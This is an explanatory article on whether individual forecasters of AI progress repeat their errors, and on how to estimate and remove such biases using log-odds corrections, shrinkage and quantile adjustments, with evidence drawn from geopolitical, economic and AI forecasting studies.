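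A forecast's score also depends on its deadline. LEAP's median expert gave 60 percent for a Millennium problem by 2040, and that forecast now has a Brier score of 0.16, even though few of the experts can have expected that to happen in 2026. Todd gave 7 percent by December 2027 and scores 0.86. Comparing the two probabilities without their deadlines would make Todd look far more pessimistic than the panel, but much of the gap may come from the 13 extra years.

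### Why errors can have opposite signs

The XPT's participants underestimated AI but overestimated climate technology, so raising all their technology forecasts would not make every forecast more accurate. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Participants also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

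Within AI too, forecasts have been too low for some measures and too high for others. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* reports that forecasters in an earlier contest underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power and the number of research publications. Their forecasts of economic indicators were slightly too high, but chance could explain the difference. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) finds a related pattern in Daniel Kokotajlo's scenario *What 2026 Looks Like*, where the technical predictions held up and the political and cultural ones mostly did not.

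These outcomes have different causes, which partly explains the errors. A lab can raise a benchmark score by building a better model, and it often aims at the benchmark directly. Public concern depends on whether people notice AI in their own lives and on what else worries them, since a person who names technology as the country's most important problem must rank it above all others. A forecaster who expects strong models to alarm the public quickly can underestimate benchmark scores and still overestimate public concern.

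Forecasters were also more accurate on some economic outcomes than others. They greatly underestimated AI revenue, but Todd notes that most correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Companies can spend heavily on AI long before it changes national statistics. On benchmarks, how far a forecast can miss in each direction depends on how high it is. A forecast of 88 percent can be at most 12 points too low, but it can be too high by much more.

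### One correction for the whole panel

AI Digest's median forecasts for 2025 were 6.6 points too low on average across the four benchmarks with percentage scores. Adding 6.6 points to each forecast to remove this shared error would have raised the Cybench forecast from 62 to about 69 percent and cut its error from 20 points to 13. But the SWE-bench Verified forecast was already 7 points too high, and the same correction would have raised it from 88 to about 95 percent, doubling its error to 14 points.

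Even this result makes the correction look better than it is, because the 6.6 points were calculated partly from the outcomes of the two forecasts they are supposed to improve. A fairer test is to estimate the correction for each benchmark from the other three. The Cybench forecast then rises by only 2 points and is still 18 points too low. The SWE-bench Verified forecast rises by 11 points to 99 percent, which is 18 points too high. The combined error grows from 27 points to 36.

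## Do individual respondents keep making the same errors?

People who forecast geopolitical events well one year tend to forecast them well the next. Nobody seems to have published comparable evidence for AI experts. An analyst also needs to know more than how well each respondent scored.

A respondent can be consistent in three ways. Opinions are stable if the person gives much the same forecast when asked again. Accuracy is stable if someone who did better than others on past questions also does better on new ones. The direction of error is stable if the person keeps forecasting too high or keeps forecasting too low. Only a stable direction of error justifies recalibration, because the analyst has to know which way to move the next forecast.

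Suppose a fourth invented forecaster, Sam, makes errors of −20, +20, −20 and +20 points on the four benchmarks. Sam's accuracy is as stable as Ruth's, since both miss by about 20 points every time. An analyst can improve Ruth's forecasts by adding 20 points, but no fixed correction helps Sam's, because his errors average zero. A respondent who answers 2060 for HLMI in every survey has a stable opinion, but nobody can yet measure its error.

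### Opinions in AI surveys

The 49 matched respondents in *Forecasting AI Progress* forecast HLMI in 2016 and again in 2019. Their combined 50 percent date moved from 2062 to 2076. The change was not statistically significant, since chance alone would produce a shift at least that large about one time in ten.

The later date came from only part of the group. In 2016, the 27 people who named years for fixed probabilities had a median 50 percent date 47 years away. In 2019 it was 40 years away, which is slightly earlier on the calendar. The other 22 gave probabilities for fixed years, and their median chance of HLMI within 40 years fell from 22 to 10 percent. The researchers tested this change separately and found it significant. The form of the question may therefore affect how people's forecasts appear to change as well as their first answers, although chance could easily produce such a difference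 in groups this small.

These group figures do not show whether the people who gave early or late dates in 2016 did so again in 2019. A group's date can stay the same while half its members move their dates earlier and half move them later, and it can shift by 14 years while everyone keeps the same rank from earliest to latest. The correlation between respondents' 2016 and 2019 dates would distinguish these cases, but the researchers do not seem to have published it.

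LEAP has a larger matched group, with 264 experts and superforecasters. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, they forecast how much AI will have affected society by 2040. They used a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute found that 74 percent of them had moved by no more than one point in about nine months, while 15 percent had moved up by more than a point and 11 percent had moved down by more than a point.

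Most panellists probably gave similar answers to one another, which may explain some of this apparent consistency. If their answers had a standard deviation of 0.63 points, two panellists picked at random would be within one point of each other 74 percent of the time. Without the actual spread of answers, or the correlation between each person's two answers, it is hard to say how much of the 74 percent reflects personal consistency.

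The share of matched experts who thought level 8 most likely rose from 38 to 53 percent, so at least 15 percent of them changed their most likely level. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, so the gap between the two groups halved in nine months. If differences between individuals can shrink as quickly, a correction estimated from last year's answers may already be too large.

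### Accuracy in geopolitical tournaments

The best evidence on lasting accuracy comes from geopolitical forecasting. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) followed 743 people through two years of the ACE tournament. Each person tried an average of 121 of the 199 questions. Because people could choose easy questions, the researchers compared each score with other people's scores on the same question.

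After the first 25 questions had closed, when people had tried only about 15 each, the researchers picked out the 100 most accurate and the 100 least accurate forecasters. The more accurate group stayed ahead by an average of about half a standard deviation for the rest of the two years. If the early scores had been pure luck, the two groups would have done equally well over that period.

Some of this consistency probably came from the forecasters' circumstances. The organisers had randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams, and with or without training, and many kept the same assignment in the second year. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.30 with teamwork and 0.17 with training, so together these could account for about 12 percent of the variation in accuracy, which an analyst might otherwise mistake for personal skill.

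Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, studied a later tournament run by the same intelligence research agency. They ordered the questions by when they resolved and compared each person's accuracy on the first half with their accuracy on the second half. The correlation was 0.36 to 0.40 among 326 volunteers in 2018, depending on the scoring method, and 0.54 to 0.66 among 547 paid online workers in 2019. The volunteers had answered 14 questions each on average and the paid workers 55, so longer records probably explain much of the difference.

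The scoring method matters because people who answer close to the deadline look more skilled than they are. Among the volunteers, predictions based on unadjusted past accuracy correlated at 0.28 with accuracy on later questions. When Himmelstein and colleagues adjusted for timing and question characteristics, the correlation rose to 0.41. LEAP largely avoids the timing problem because its panellists all answer in the same few weeks.

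Himmelstein and colleagues also tested whether intelligence tests and similar measures could replace a track record. These measures helped at first, but past performance became more useful once about 20 of the tournament's questions had resolved. Among the volunteers, the number of forecasts a person had made was the useful part of that early record, and past accuracy became the better guide only after about 40 questions.

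Other studies disagree about how long accuracy lasts. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reviews one study that split each person's questions into two random halves and found a correlation of 0.75 between accuracy on the two. Another study compared forecasters' ranks from one tournament season to the next and found correlations of only 0.37 and 0.44. Random halves cover the same months, so a person who was unusually attentive that year does well on both. The season-to-season correlations are a better guide to recalibration, which always applies an old record to new questions. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) gives a higher year-to-year correlation of 0.65, from Philip Tetlock's book on superforecasters, so the correlation seems to depend on the years and the measure.

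Superforecasters are the best-known example of lasting accuracy. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that roughly 70 percent of them kept their status from one year to the next. According to *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, they stayed highly accurate for two years running, even though people selected partly for good luck should fall back towards the average. But the organisers had also put them in elite teams, and good teammates would have made even a lucky winner more accurate the following year.

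### How long a record has to be

A formula from psychological testing shows how quickly a record becomes informative. Suppose that people's scores on any two questions have a correlation of r. Then a share r of the variation in scores on one question comes from lasting differences between people, and the remaining 1 − r is noise. Averaging over k questions leaves the lasting differences unchanged but divides the variance of the noise by k. The share of the variation in people's averages that reflects lasting differences is therefore:

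reliability = r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula. Reliability ranges from 0, where the differences between people's averages are all noise, to 1, where they contain no noise. It is also the expected correlation between people's averages on k questions and their averages on another k questions of the same kind.

With r = 0.03, ten questions give a reliability of 0.30 / 1.27, or 0.24. The 0.03 is only illustrative, because nobody seems to have measured the correlation for AI questions. The table shows how much the reliability depends on r.

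| Resolved questions | Reliability if r = 0.01 | Reliability if r = 0.03 | Reliability if r = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| 38 | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| 129 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

The geopolitical studies suggest that a correlation of 0.03 is a reasonable guess. Mellers and colleagues report a reliability of 0.88 for their two years of questions, which implies a correlation of about 0.04 based on all 199 questions, or 0.06 based on the 121 that people tried on average. Himmelstein and colleagues' results imply roughly 0.04 to 0.09. But the lower correlations between seasons would imply only about 0.01 if people had answered 50 questions in each season.

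If r is 0.03, a record of four tasks from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI is almost useless, since 89 percent of the apparent differences between respondents would be noise. A record of all 38 resolved questions in the XPT would have a reliability of 0.54, but only some of those questions were about AI. LEAP's panellists will have been asked 129 questions after about two years, but it will take much longer for that many to resolve.

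Respondents' records on AI questions may also be less informative than the formula implies, because the formula assumes that the noise on one question is unrelated to the noise on the next. A single misjudgement about the pace of AI can affect many of a respondent's answers in the same year and make their record look more reliable than it is.

The same formula works for signed errors, which recalibration needs, but the correlation may be quite different. Sam's large misses would make Sam's scores easy to predict, but the positive and negative errors would cancel out.

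### The direction of error

An analyst can learn something about the direction of a person's errors before any questions resolve. When two people forecast the same number, the difference between their errors equals the difference between their forecasts, because the outcome cancels out. Ruth's four forecasts average 52 and the panel's average 61, so her individual bias is −9 whatever the outcomes are.

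Whether that bias is a fault depends on the outcomes. In the example, the outcomes averaged 72, so the panel was too low and Ruth was even lower. If they had averaged 52, Ruth would have been right on average and the panel nine points too high. Her individual bias would still have been −9, but correcting it would have made her forecasts worse.

A lasting habit of forecasting higher or lower than one's peers is therefore an individual bias in the sense used here. Patton and Timmermann (2010), in *Why Do Forecasters Disagree?*, found that differences of opinion among economic forecasters persist over time. Differences in information could not explain the pattern, so they concluded that the forecasters relied on different prior beliefs or models. AI experts may well have equally lasting beliefs about the pace of progress. But economists forecast the same few variables year after year, while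 AI benchmarks can go from nearly impossible to nearly solved in a year or two, so an AI expert's habit may be less likely to carry over from one question to the next.

The evidence from AI forecasts is mixed. In AI Digest's survey for 2025, people who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts than people who expected it later, according to Epoch AI. This suggests that general optimism about AI affects answers to several questions. But *Forecasting AI Progress* found no significant relationship in its main 2019 sample between people's dates for HLMI and their dates for nearer milestones. Each person in that survey forecast only three milestones, so noise could have hidden a weak relationship. A person could also reasonably expect both rapid progress on benchmarks and late HLMI if they think benchmarks measure little of what real-world work requires.

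In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast the benchmark questions about as accurately as everyone else. Their average score was −0.01, compared with 0.06 for the others. Higher scores are better, and individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2, so chance could easily explain such a small gap. Higher forecasts would have improved accuracy on Cybench and reduced it on SWE-bench Verified.

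Groups with similar scores can still have opposite biases. If one group's forecasts had been ten points too high on every benchmark and the other's ten points too low, the groups would have been equally accurate, and an analyst could have improved both. Epoch AI's comparison does not report how far too high or too low each group's forecasts were on average, so it does not show whether correcting them would have helped.

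Some apparent biases come from when people answered. On FrontierMath, the median forecast before OpenAI announced o3 was about 30 percent below the eventual result, and the median afterwards was about 10 percent above it. An analyst who ignored the dates might mistake the effect of this news for pessimism among early respondents and optimism among late ones.

People may also repeat errors in how confident they are. Atanasov and Himmelstein report results from an earlier study of political experts by Tetlock. Experts' calibration on short-term forecasts had a correlation of 0.53 with their calibration on long-term ones, and the correlation between calibration inside and outside their specialty was 0.39. The first result suggests that short-term forecasts could help an analyst judge long-term ones. But poor calibration can come from overconfidence or excessive caution, and these correlations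 do not separate the two. An analyst would need to know which it was before making anyone's forecasts more or less extreme.

A quick test of confidence is not a good substitute for past forecasts. Himmelstein and colleagues gave participants a true-or-false quiz about politics and asked how sure they were of their answers. Overconfident people were slightly worse forecasters, but the correlation was only about 0.15 in each of the two seasons.

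AI Digest's respondents could add to each forecast a range that they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the outcome. Across seven questions, about 77 percent of the ranges contained the outcome, close to the 80 percent target. The share was 58 percent for AI companies' revenue and as high as 87 percent for SWE-bench Verified. An analyst could not use these answers to identify the overconfident respondents, because each person gave at most seven ranges. Even if the questions were unrelated, about one in seven perfectly calibrated people would miss three or more of the seven outcomes by chance.

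### Respondents who correct themselves

A respondent's bias may disappear when they notice it, even if it was real and the analyst estimated it well. If the analyst then applies the old correction, the forecast gets corrected twice.

Ruth's forecasts were 20 points too low on average. If she notices and raises her new forecasts by 5 points, they are still 15 points too low, and a full correction of 20 points leaves them 5 points too high, which is an improvement. But if she raises them by 15 points, they are only 5 points too low, and the same correction leaves them 15 points too high. A full correction helps only if the person has removed less than half of the error. Half the correction is safer, because it helps as long as the person has removed less than three quarters of the error.

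Todd has published enough of his own LEAP record to show how this could happen with a real panellist. He joined in August 2025 and gave what he calls rushed forecasts. By October 2026 he counted three that were within his stated ranges and two that had missed, both because progress was much faster than he expected. One miss was on FrontierMath, and the other was on LiveCodeBench Pro, where he forecast a best score of 23 percent at the end of 2026 and AI passed that score a year early. Todd had also published less formal projections in March 2025, and he judges that about three were on track and three or four were too slow.

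Todd writes that by the end of 2025 he had corrected the two mistakes behind his misses, relying too much on the old trend and misreading growth in benchmark scores, and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. In spring 2026 he forecast a six-hour METR time horizon, with a range of about five to nine hours, and by October this forecast seemed on track. An analyst might reasonably have raised all of Todd's forecasts because of his earlier misses, but doubling this one would have made it 12 hours, well above the top of his range.

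Todd's forecast of AI revenue may even turn out to be too high, in which case raising it would have made it less accurate. The case shows how double correction can happen but not how often, because it relies on a handful of forecasts and on Todd's own explanation of why they changed. Someone who publishes a list of their mistakes may also be unusually quick to learn from them.

Evidence from geopolitical forecasting suggests that feedback does not quickly erase differences in accuracy. Mellers and colleagues updated people's Brier scores whenever a question closed, yet the gap between the early leaders and the early stragglers remained. But the study measured accuracy relative to other forecasters, so both groups could have improved together. Practice may also have helped people catch up, since the correlation between accuracy and performance on a reasoning test fell from 0.22 on the first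 50 questions to 0.10 on the last 50.

People forecasting AI progress may find it easier to correct a bias than these participants did. From a Brier score, people can learn how far off they were on average, but not whether to raise or lower their next forecast. A panellist whose benchmark forecasts all turned out too low has a much clearer reason to raise the next ones, and may learn this from the news before the organisers send out scores. Analysts should therefore check whether a person's errors have shrunk between surveys before applying an old correction.

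### What nobody has measured for AI experts

Nobody seems to have published the correlation between AI experts' accuracy on one set of AI questions and their accuracy on a later set. Similar correlations also seem to be unpublished for the direction of their errors, their overconfidence, and how much they change after seeing their own results. *Forecasting AI Progress* describes a plan to score individuals as more milestones resolved, but as of January 2022 it counted only two of the 2016 milestones as achieved.

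Finding out whether experts in general repeat their errors is much easier than estimating one expert's bias, because an analyst can combine evidence from hundreds of people. Suppose the measured correlation between people's average errors in two periods was 0.3. With 49 people, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 0.02 to 0.54, which is too wide to be much use. With LEAP's 264 matched panellists, it would run from about 0.19 to 0.41.

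LEAP's organisers could start looking for repeated errors before many more questions resolve. They could measure how far each panellist's forecasts were above or below the panel's average in two batches of surveys, and check whether the same people were high or low both times. They would still need the outcomes to tell which of those people were wrong.

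## How is a respondent's bias estimated and removed?

An analyst can use a respondent's resolved forecasts to correct new ones in five steps: collect the record, fit a correction to it, shrink that correction toward the panel's, apply it to the new forecasts, and combine the results. Nobody seems to have published a person-by-person correction of experts' forecasts about AI, so the evidence on how well the steps work comes from geopolitics, economics and political science, and from one test in which AI models made the forecasts.

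### Collecting the record

The analyst rewrites every question in the record so that "yes" means faster progress, and replaces the probability p with 1 − p wherever the rewrite reverses a question's meaning. Someone who expects slow progress will give a low probability to "an AI model will pass this test by 2027" and a high one to "no AI model will pass this test by 2027". If the record mixes the two wordings, the errors cancel and hide a strong bias.

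The record should include only questions whose deadlines have passed. Before its deadline, a question can only resolve "yes", so including questions that haven't reached their deadlines would make respondents look more cautious than they were and lead the analyst to correct them too much.

### Slope and shift

Most corrections for probabilities work on the log-odds, written logit(p), which is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). It is 0 at 50 percent, −1.39 at 20 percent and +1.39 at 80 percent. The linear log-odds function turns a stated probability p into a corrected one, p′:

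logit(p′) = g × logit(p) + d

The slope g corrects for underconfidence when it is above 1, by moving forecasts away from 50 percent, and for overconfidence when it is below 1, by moving them toward 50 percent. The shift d corrects for a respondent's tendency to answer too low or too high, and a positive shift raises every forecast. Forecasts stay the same when g = 1 and d = 0.

| Stated forecast | g = 2, d = 0 | g = 0.5, d = 0 | g = 1, d = 0.8 |
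|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 25% | 20% |
| 20% | 6% | 33% | 36% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 69% |
| 80% | 94% | 67% | 90% |
| 95% | 99.7% | 81% | 98% |

The shift moves a forecast of 50 percent by 19 points but one of 95 percent by only 3, so corrected forecasts stay between 0 and 100 percent. Forecasts of exactly 0 or 100 percent have no log-odds, so analysts usually first replace them with values such as 0.1 and 99.9 percent.

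The analyst estimates g and d by finding the pair of values that makes the actual outcomes most likely. Each candidate pair gives a corrected probability for what happened on each question, and the best pair is the one that makes the product of these probabilities largest. Some analysts instead choose the pair with the lowest average Brier score. With either method, a dozen answers are too few to estimate both numbers reliably for one person, and the slope is especially hard to estimate if the person has rarely given a very high or very low forecast. When records are short, it is reasonable to use one slope for the whole panel and estimate only the shift for each person.

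### Shrinking a personal correction

Suppose that Ruth, the most cautious of the invented forecasters, joins a larger panel that gives probabilities. The panel's average shift is 0.8, so its members have generally given probabilities that were too low. Ruth's record gives a raw shift of 1.8, so events she put at 20 percent happened about 60 percent of the time.

How far to trust the difference between 1.8 and 0.8 depends on two variances. The variance between people measures how much respondents' lasting shifts really differ, and here it is 0.09. The sampling variance measures how much a raw shift would vary by luck alone in a record as short as Ruth's. Here it is 0.36, about what a dozen unrelated questions would leave. The analyst keeps this share of the difference:

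weight = 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.36) = 0.2

shrunken shift = 0.8 + 0.2 × (1.8 − 0.8) = 1.0

If Ruth now says 20 percent, adding 1.0 to the log-odds gives 40 percent. The panel's correction alone would give 36 percent, so Ruth's record adds only four points. Her own correction without shrinkage would give 60 percent. A record four times as long would cut the sampling variance to 0.09, raise the weight on her record to 0.5 and give a corrected forecast of 48 percent.

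The weight equals the reliability in the Spearman-Brown formula, which is the share of the apparent differences between people that will last. The analyst can estimate the variance between people by subtracting the sampling variance from the variance of everyone's raw shifts, which is 0.45 in this example. If nothing is left, the record shows no lasting differences and everyone should get the panel's correction.

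When everyone answers the same questions, the sampling variance is easy to misjudge because a lucky or unlucky run of outcomes moves all the raw shifts together. This makes the panel's 0.8 uncertain but has little effect on the gaps between people. In AI, one burst of progress can decide many questions at once, so the panel's own shift may need shrinking toward zero. For economic forecasts, *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) recommends correcting a combined forecast for its past error with a coefficient of around 0.5 as a robust starting point. Halving the panel's shift in the example would turn a stated 20 percent into 27 percent instead of 36.

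### Correcting before or after averaging

Turner and colleagues (2014), whose work Han and Budescu extend, compared several ways of correcting and combining geopolitical forecasts. They used forecasts that 1,401 volunteers in the ACE tournament made on 176 questions of the form "will this happen by that date?" They fitted each method to 90 percent of the questions, scored it on the other 10 percent, and repeated this until they had held out each question once.

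| Method | Average Brier score | Improvement on simple average |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average of stated probabilities | about 0.153 | |
| Average the probabilities, then correct | 0.120 | 21.9% |
| Correct everyone alike, then average the probabilities | 0.123 | 19.7% |
| Correct everyone alike, then average the log-odds | 0.112 | 26.7% |
| Correct each person separately, then average the probabilities | 0.141 | 8% |
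| Correct each person separately, then average the log-odds | 0.110 | 28.2% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from a correction that was the same for everyone. Letting it differ by person lowered the best score from 0.112 to 0.110, which raised the improvement by only 1.5 percentage points. The personal version was worse on 131 of the 176 questions, so its small advantage came from large gains on a minority of them. When the researchers averaged probabilities instead of log-odds, personal corrections clearly made the results worse. Turner and colleagues concluded that personal corrections were not worth the extra complexity.

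The scale matters because averaging log-odds gives more weight to confident forecasts. If one person says 2 percent and another says 50 percent, the average probability is 26 percent, but averaging the log-odds gives about 12 percent.

Turner and colleagues recommend correcting respondents' forecasts before averaging their log-odds. When everyone gets the same correction, the order makes no difference to the average log-odds, because multiplying every respondent's log-odds by g and adding d also multiplies the average by g and adds d. The order matters only when the analyst averages probabilities or gives people different corrections.

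Personal differences in shift cancel out in the average when everyone answers every question, as with the individual biases of Ruth, Omar and Li. Turner's volunteers chose which questions to answer, so correcting for personal shifts could still improve the average somewhat. LEAP's panellists answer nearly all the questions, so the same correction would probably help even less there. Correcting for personal slopes could still help, and either correction could change a median.

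The test may have slightly disadvantaged personal corrections. The researchers chose the common correction to make the combined forecast match the outcomes, but they chose the personal ones to make each individual's forecasts match them. An average of well-calibrated forecasts is often too cautious. If several people with different evidence each say 70 percent, their combined evidence may justify more than 70. An analyst can deal with this by correcting the average again. Many volunteers also had very short records, and at least two had answered only one question, so shrinkage gave them almost the same correction as everyone else.

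The numbers Turner and colleagues estimated should not be carried over to AI. Their best common correction had a slope of 1.16 and a shift of −0.70, which turns 50 percent into 33 percent and 20 percent into 9 percent. The volunteers had overestimated how often the status quo would change, and most of the events never happened. The XPT's participants made the opposite error about AI benchmarks, so this correction would have made their forecasts worse.

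### Quantiles and whole distributions

A respondent who gives quantiles can misplace the median, misjudge the width of the range, or do both. Clemen and Lichtendahl correct the median by multiplying it by one number. They then correct the width by multiplying the distances from the median to the lower and upper quantiles by two other numbers, one for each distance.

They illustrate this with an expert who had estimated how many radar-tracked objects went into orbit in each of 26 years. The expert's ranges ran from the 5th to the 95th percentile, so two or three of the 26 outcomes should have fallen outside them, but 18 did. The middle estimates of the three multipliers were 0.41 for the median, 2.07 for the lower distance and 7.73 for the upper one. For the following year the expert gave 572, 712 and 865. The correction goes as follows:

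median: 0.41 × 712 = 292

lower quantile: 292 − 2.07 × (712 − 572) = 2

upper quantile: 292 + 7.73 × (865 − 712) = 1,475

Clemen and Lichtendahl allow for uncertainty about the multipliers and get three corrected quantiles of 2, 335 and 1,490. When they shrink the expert's multipliers toward those of six colleagues, the corrected quantiles become 0, 374 and 1,418. The model can also correct a new expert who has no record by treating the person as a typical member of the group, which changes stated quantiles of 400, 450 and 500 to 38, 417 and 1,202.

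Clemen and Lichtendahl do not compare these corrected ranges with later outcomes, so the example shows how the method works but not whether it helps. Recalibration can remove an expert's overconfidence, but it cannot add knowledge the expert lacks. In this example, the corrected range is wider than the full range of the 26 past outcomes (12 to 823), so a reader could have done about as well by ignoring the expert and looking at the history.

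For LEAP's benchmark questions, multiplying quantiles could produce scores below 0 or above 100 percent. An analyst can avoid this by applying the slope and shift to the log-odds of the score itself.

The European Central Bank's forecasters instead divide their probability among ranges, or bins, of inflation, growth or unemployment. Han and Budescu correct these answers with a single number. They first add up the bins to get cumulative probabilities, the chance that the outcome falls in a given bin or a lower one. They then apply the log-odds function to each cumulative probability. The slope is free, but it determines the shift:

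d = (g − 1) × ln(C − 1), where C is the number of bins

In early 2001 one forecaster gave 15, 50, 30 and 5 percent to the fourth, fifth, sixth and seventh of nine inflation bins. Inflation turned out to be 2.35 percent, in the sixth bin. The best slope in hindsight was 0.62, which turns the cumulative probabilities of 15, 65 and 95 percent into 13, 40 and 74 percent. This raises the probability of the sixth bin from 30 to 34 percent and the seventh from 5 to 26 percent.

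This correction flattened the forecast and also moved it upwards, because a slope of 0.62 comes with a shift of −0.79. A single number can't distinguish overconfidence from a tendency to expect too little inflation. An AI survey that used this method would have the same problem, since its respondents may well be both overconfident and too cautious about progress.

Choosing the best slope for each forecast in hindsight cut the average score by roughly half, but this requires knowing the outcome. In a more realistic test, Han and Budescu took the slope that would have worked best for the group's average forecast in the previous period and applied it to everyone's new forecasts. They could not estimate personal slopes because the group of forecasters kept changing. The table gives the average score before and after correction, on their version of the Brier scale.

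| Forecast for | Inflation | Growth | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current year | 0.090 → 0.061 | 0.186 → 0.127 | 0.071 → 0.048 |
| Next year | 0.255 → 0.252 | 0.365 → 0.406 | 0.168 → 0.175 |
| Year after next | 0.275 → 0.365 | 0.320 → 0.472 | 0.263 → 0.305 |
| Five or six years ahead | 0.320 → 0.333 | 0.364 → 0.369 | 0.527 → 0.594 |

The correction improved 79 percent of the current-year forecasts and cut their average score by about a third, but it made almost all forecasts at longer horizons worse. Delay is one likely reason. A forecast for two years ahead takes two years to resolve, and the correction learned from it then applies to outcomes another two years away, when the economy may have changed.

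This is a stricter test than the one Turner and colleagues used, because their left-out questions came from the same period as the rest. It is also closer to the conditions of an AI survey. An analyst who wants to correct ten-year forecasts about AI using other ten-year forecasts has to start with those from 2016, which are only now old enough to score.

### Forecast years

When respondents name the year by which they see a 50 percent chance of a milestone, their bias is easiest to express as the ratio of the actual wait to the stated wait. Suppose a respondent in 2016 said 2024 and the milestone arrived in 2020. The stated wait was eight years and the actual wait was four, so the ratio is 0.5. If this ratio recurs across the respondent's past forecasts, the analyst halves the waits in their new ones. Subtracting four years from every date would work badly, because it would barely change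 a 40-year forecast and would move a three-year forecast into the past.

Milestones that have not happened yet are censored observations, for which we know only the minimum wait. Leaving them out biases the estimate because the remaining milestones are the ones that came early.

The following invented record, from a survey in 2016, shows the size of the problem at the end of 2026.

| Milestone | Stated wait | Actual wait | Ratio |
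|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 years | 4 years | 0.5 |
| B | 12 years | 6 years | 0.5 |
| C | 18 years | 9 years | 0.5 |
| D | 5 years | more than 10 years | more than 2 |

An analyst who drops milestone D gets a factor of 0.5, which turns a new 20-year forecast into 10 years. If the analyst instead pretends that D arrived at the end of 2026, the factor is about 0.71 and the forecast becomes 14 years. That is still too low, because D's ratio must end up above 2.

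The better method is to assume a distribution for the ratios and find the factor that makes the whole record most likely. For A, B and C, the analyst uses the probability density at the observed ratio, and for D, the probability that the ratio is greater than 2. If the logarithms of the ratios follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.8, the best factor is about 0.78, and the 20-year forecast becomes nearly 16 years. Including D, the unfinished milestone, therefore removes more than half of the apparent bias.

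Four milestones alone are far too few for a personal correction, so the analyst would then shrink the logarithm of the factor toward the panel's, as with Ruth's shift. Respondents who also give 10 and 90 percent years may need a second factor to widen or narrow the gap between those years. Levermore tried rescaling the 2016 panel's dates by a common factor, but this did not improve them. Nobody seems to have tried personal factors on an AI survey.

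### A published correction for a whole panel

Bright Line Watch, a research group that surveys political scientists about American democracy, already publishes corrected forecasts beside the stated ones. Its experts had been too pessimistic. In *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*, Little analysed 69 resolved questions about events that would be bad for democracy, with an average of 254 forecasts each. The experts gave these events an average probability of about 45 percent, but only 22 percent of them happened.

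To correct the panel, Little fitted a smooth curve relating the median forecast for an event to how often events with similar medians occurred. The curve is more flexible than a slope and a shift, so it can change some parts of the scale much more than others. Of the 40 events with a median below 50 percent, only one happened, while 13 of the 16 with a median above 75 percent did. The curve therefore leaves very high forecasts almost unchanged and cuts middling ones sharply. The forecast that President Trump would create a board to review generals fell from 70 to 41 percent, and the forecast that the Senate parliamentarian would be removed by June 2025 fell from 50 to 14 percent.

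This is a correction for the group, and no expert gets a personal one. The table shows its effect on the Brier score.

| Forecast | As stated | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Individual experts, on average | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Panel median | 0.17 | 0.10 |

Someone who gave every event the base rate of 22 percent would also have scored about 0.17, so the uncorrected median was no more accurate than that. The corrected median was much better, which suggests that the experts knew which events were more likely and mainly got the overall level of their probabilities wrong.

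The 0.10 probably makes the correction look better than it is. Little doesn't describe testing the curve on events left out of the fitting, and a flexible curve can fit chance patterns in a set of 69 events, only about 15 of which happened. Little also points out that the outcomes are related. In October 2024 the average forecast was 44 percent but only 11 percent of the events happened, so one unusual period may account for much of the correction.

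Bright Line Watch still uses the method. It surveyed 568 political scientists in July 2026, according to its *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026). For six events, its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lists the experts' median and the corrected median alongside forecasts from Metaculus and several AI systems. Because the organisers published these corrections before the outcomes were known, the six events will be a fairer test, though a very small one.

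Little's results also suggest that a more individualized correction might work. Experts who gave American democracy the lowest ratings were the most pessimistic about future events, and those who had completed only one or two surveys were more pessimistic than those who had completed ten or more. Specialists in American politics were the least pessimistic, but still overestimated by almost 20 points. An analyst could use these traits to shrink each person's estimated bias toward that of similar people instead of the whole panel. That might help most with new respondents, who have no record of their own.

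### Language models with long records

Human respondents rarely have enough resolved forecasts for a good test of personal corrections, but AI models do. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (September 2026), Peng, Luo and colleagues analysed forecasts by 70 language models on ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about real-world events. They put the models into 16 overlapping groups, each with more than 1,000 questions that every member had answered. They used about half of the questions to fit corrections and combinations of the forecasts, and the other half to score them.

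In each group they set aside the most accurate model and tested whether the weaker ones could match it. They corrected each weaker model with its own slope and shift, using the same log-odds function as Turner and colleagues. The best corrected model matched the group's strongest model in seven of the 16 groups. The best pair of weaker models, combined using weights learned from past questions, matched the strongest model in 11 groups. The best corrected model matched the best pair in only two groups.

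Short records can't explain the result, because each model had at least about 500 questions for estimating its correction, far more than any AI expert has. A correction can use only what one forecaster knows, while a pair of forecasters can combine different information and cancel some of the noise.

The comparison somewhat favored the pairs, though. Peng and colleagues chose the best pair by its score on the test questions, and there were many more pairs than single models. In the largest group, 17 weaker models gave 136 possible pairs. The weights in the winning pairs also did not have to add up to 1, so they corrected the forecasts as well as combining them. In nine groups the weights added up to about 0.8 or less, which lowered every combined forecast. In one of these groups, two forecasts of 60 percent became a combined forecast of 40 percent.

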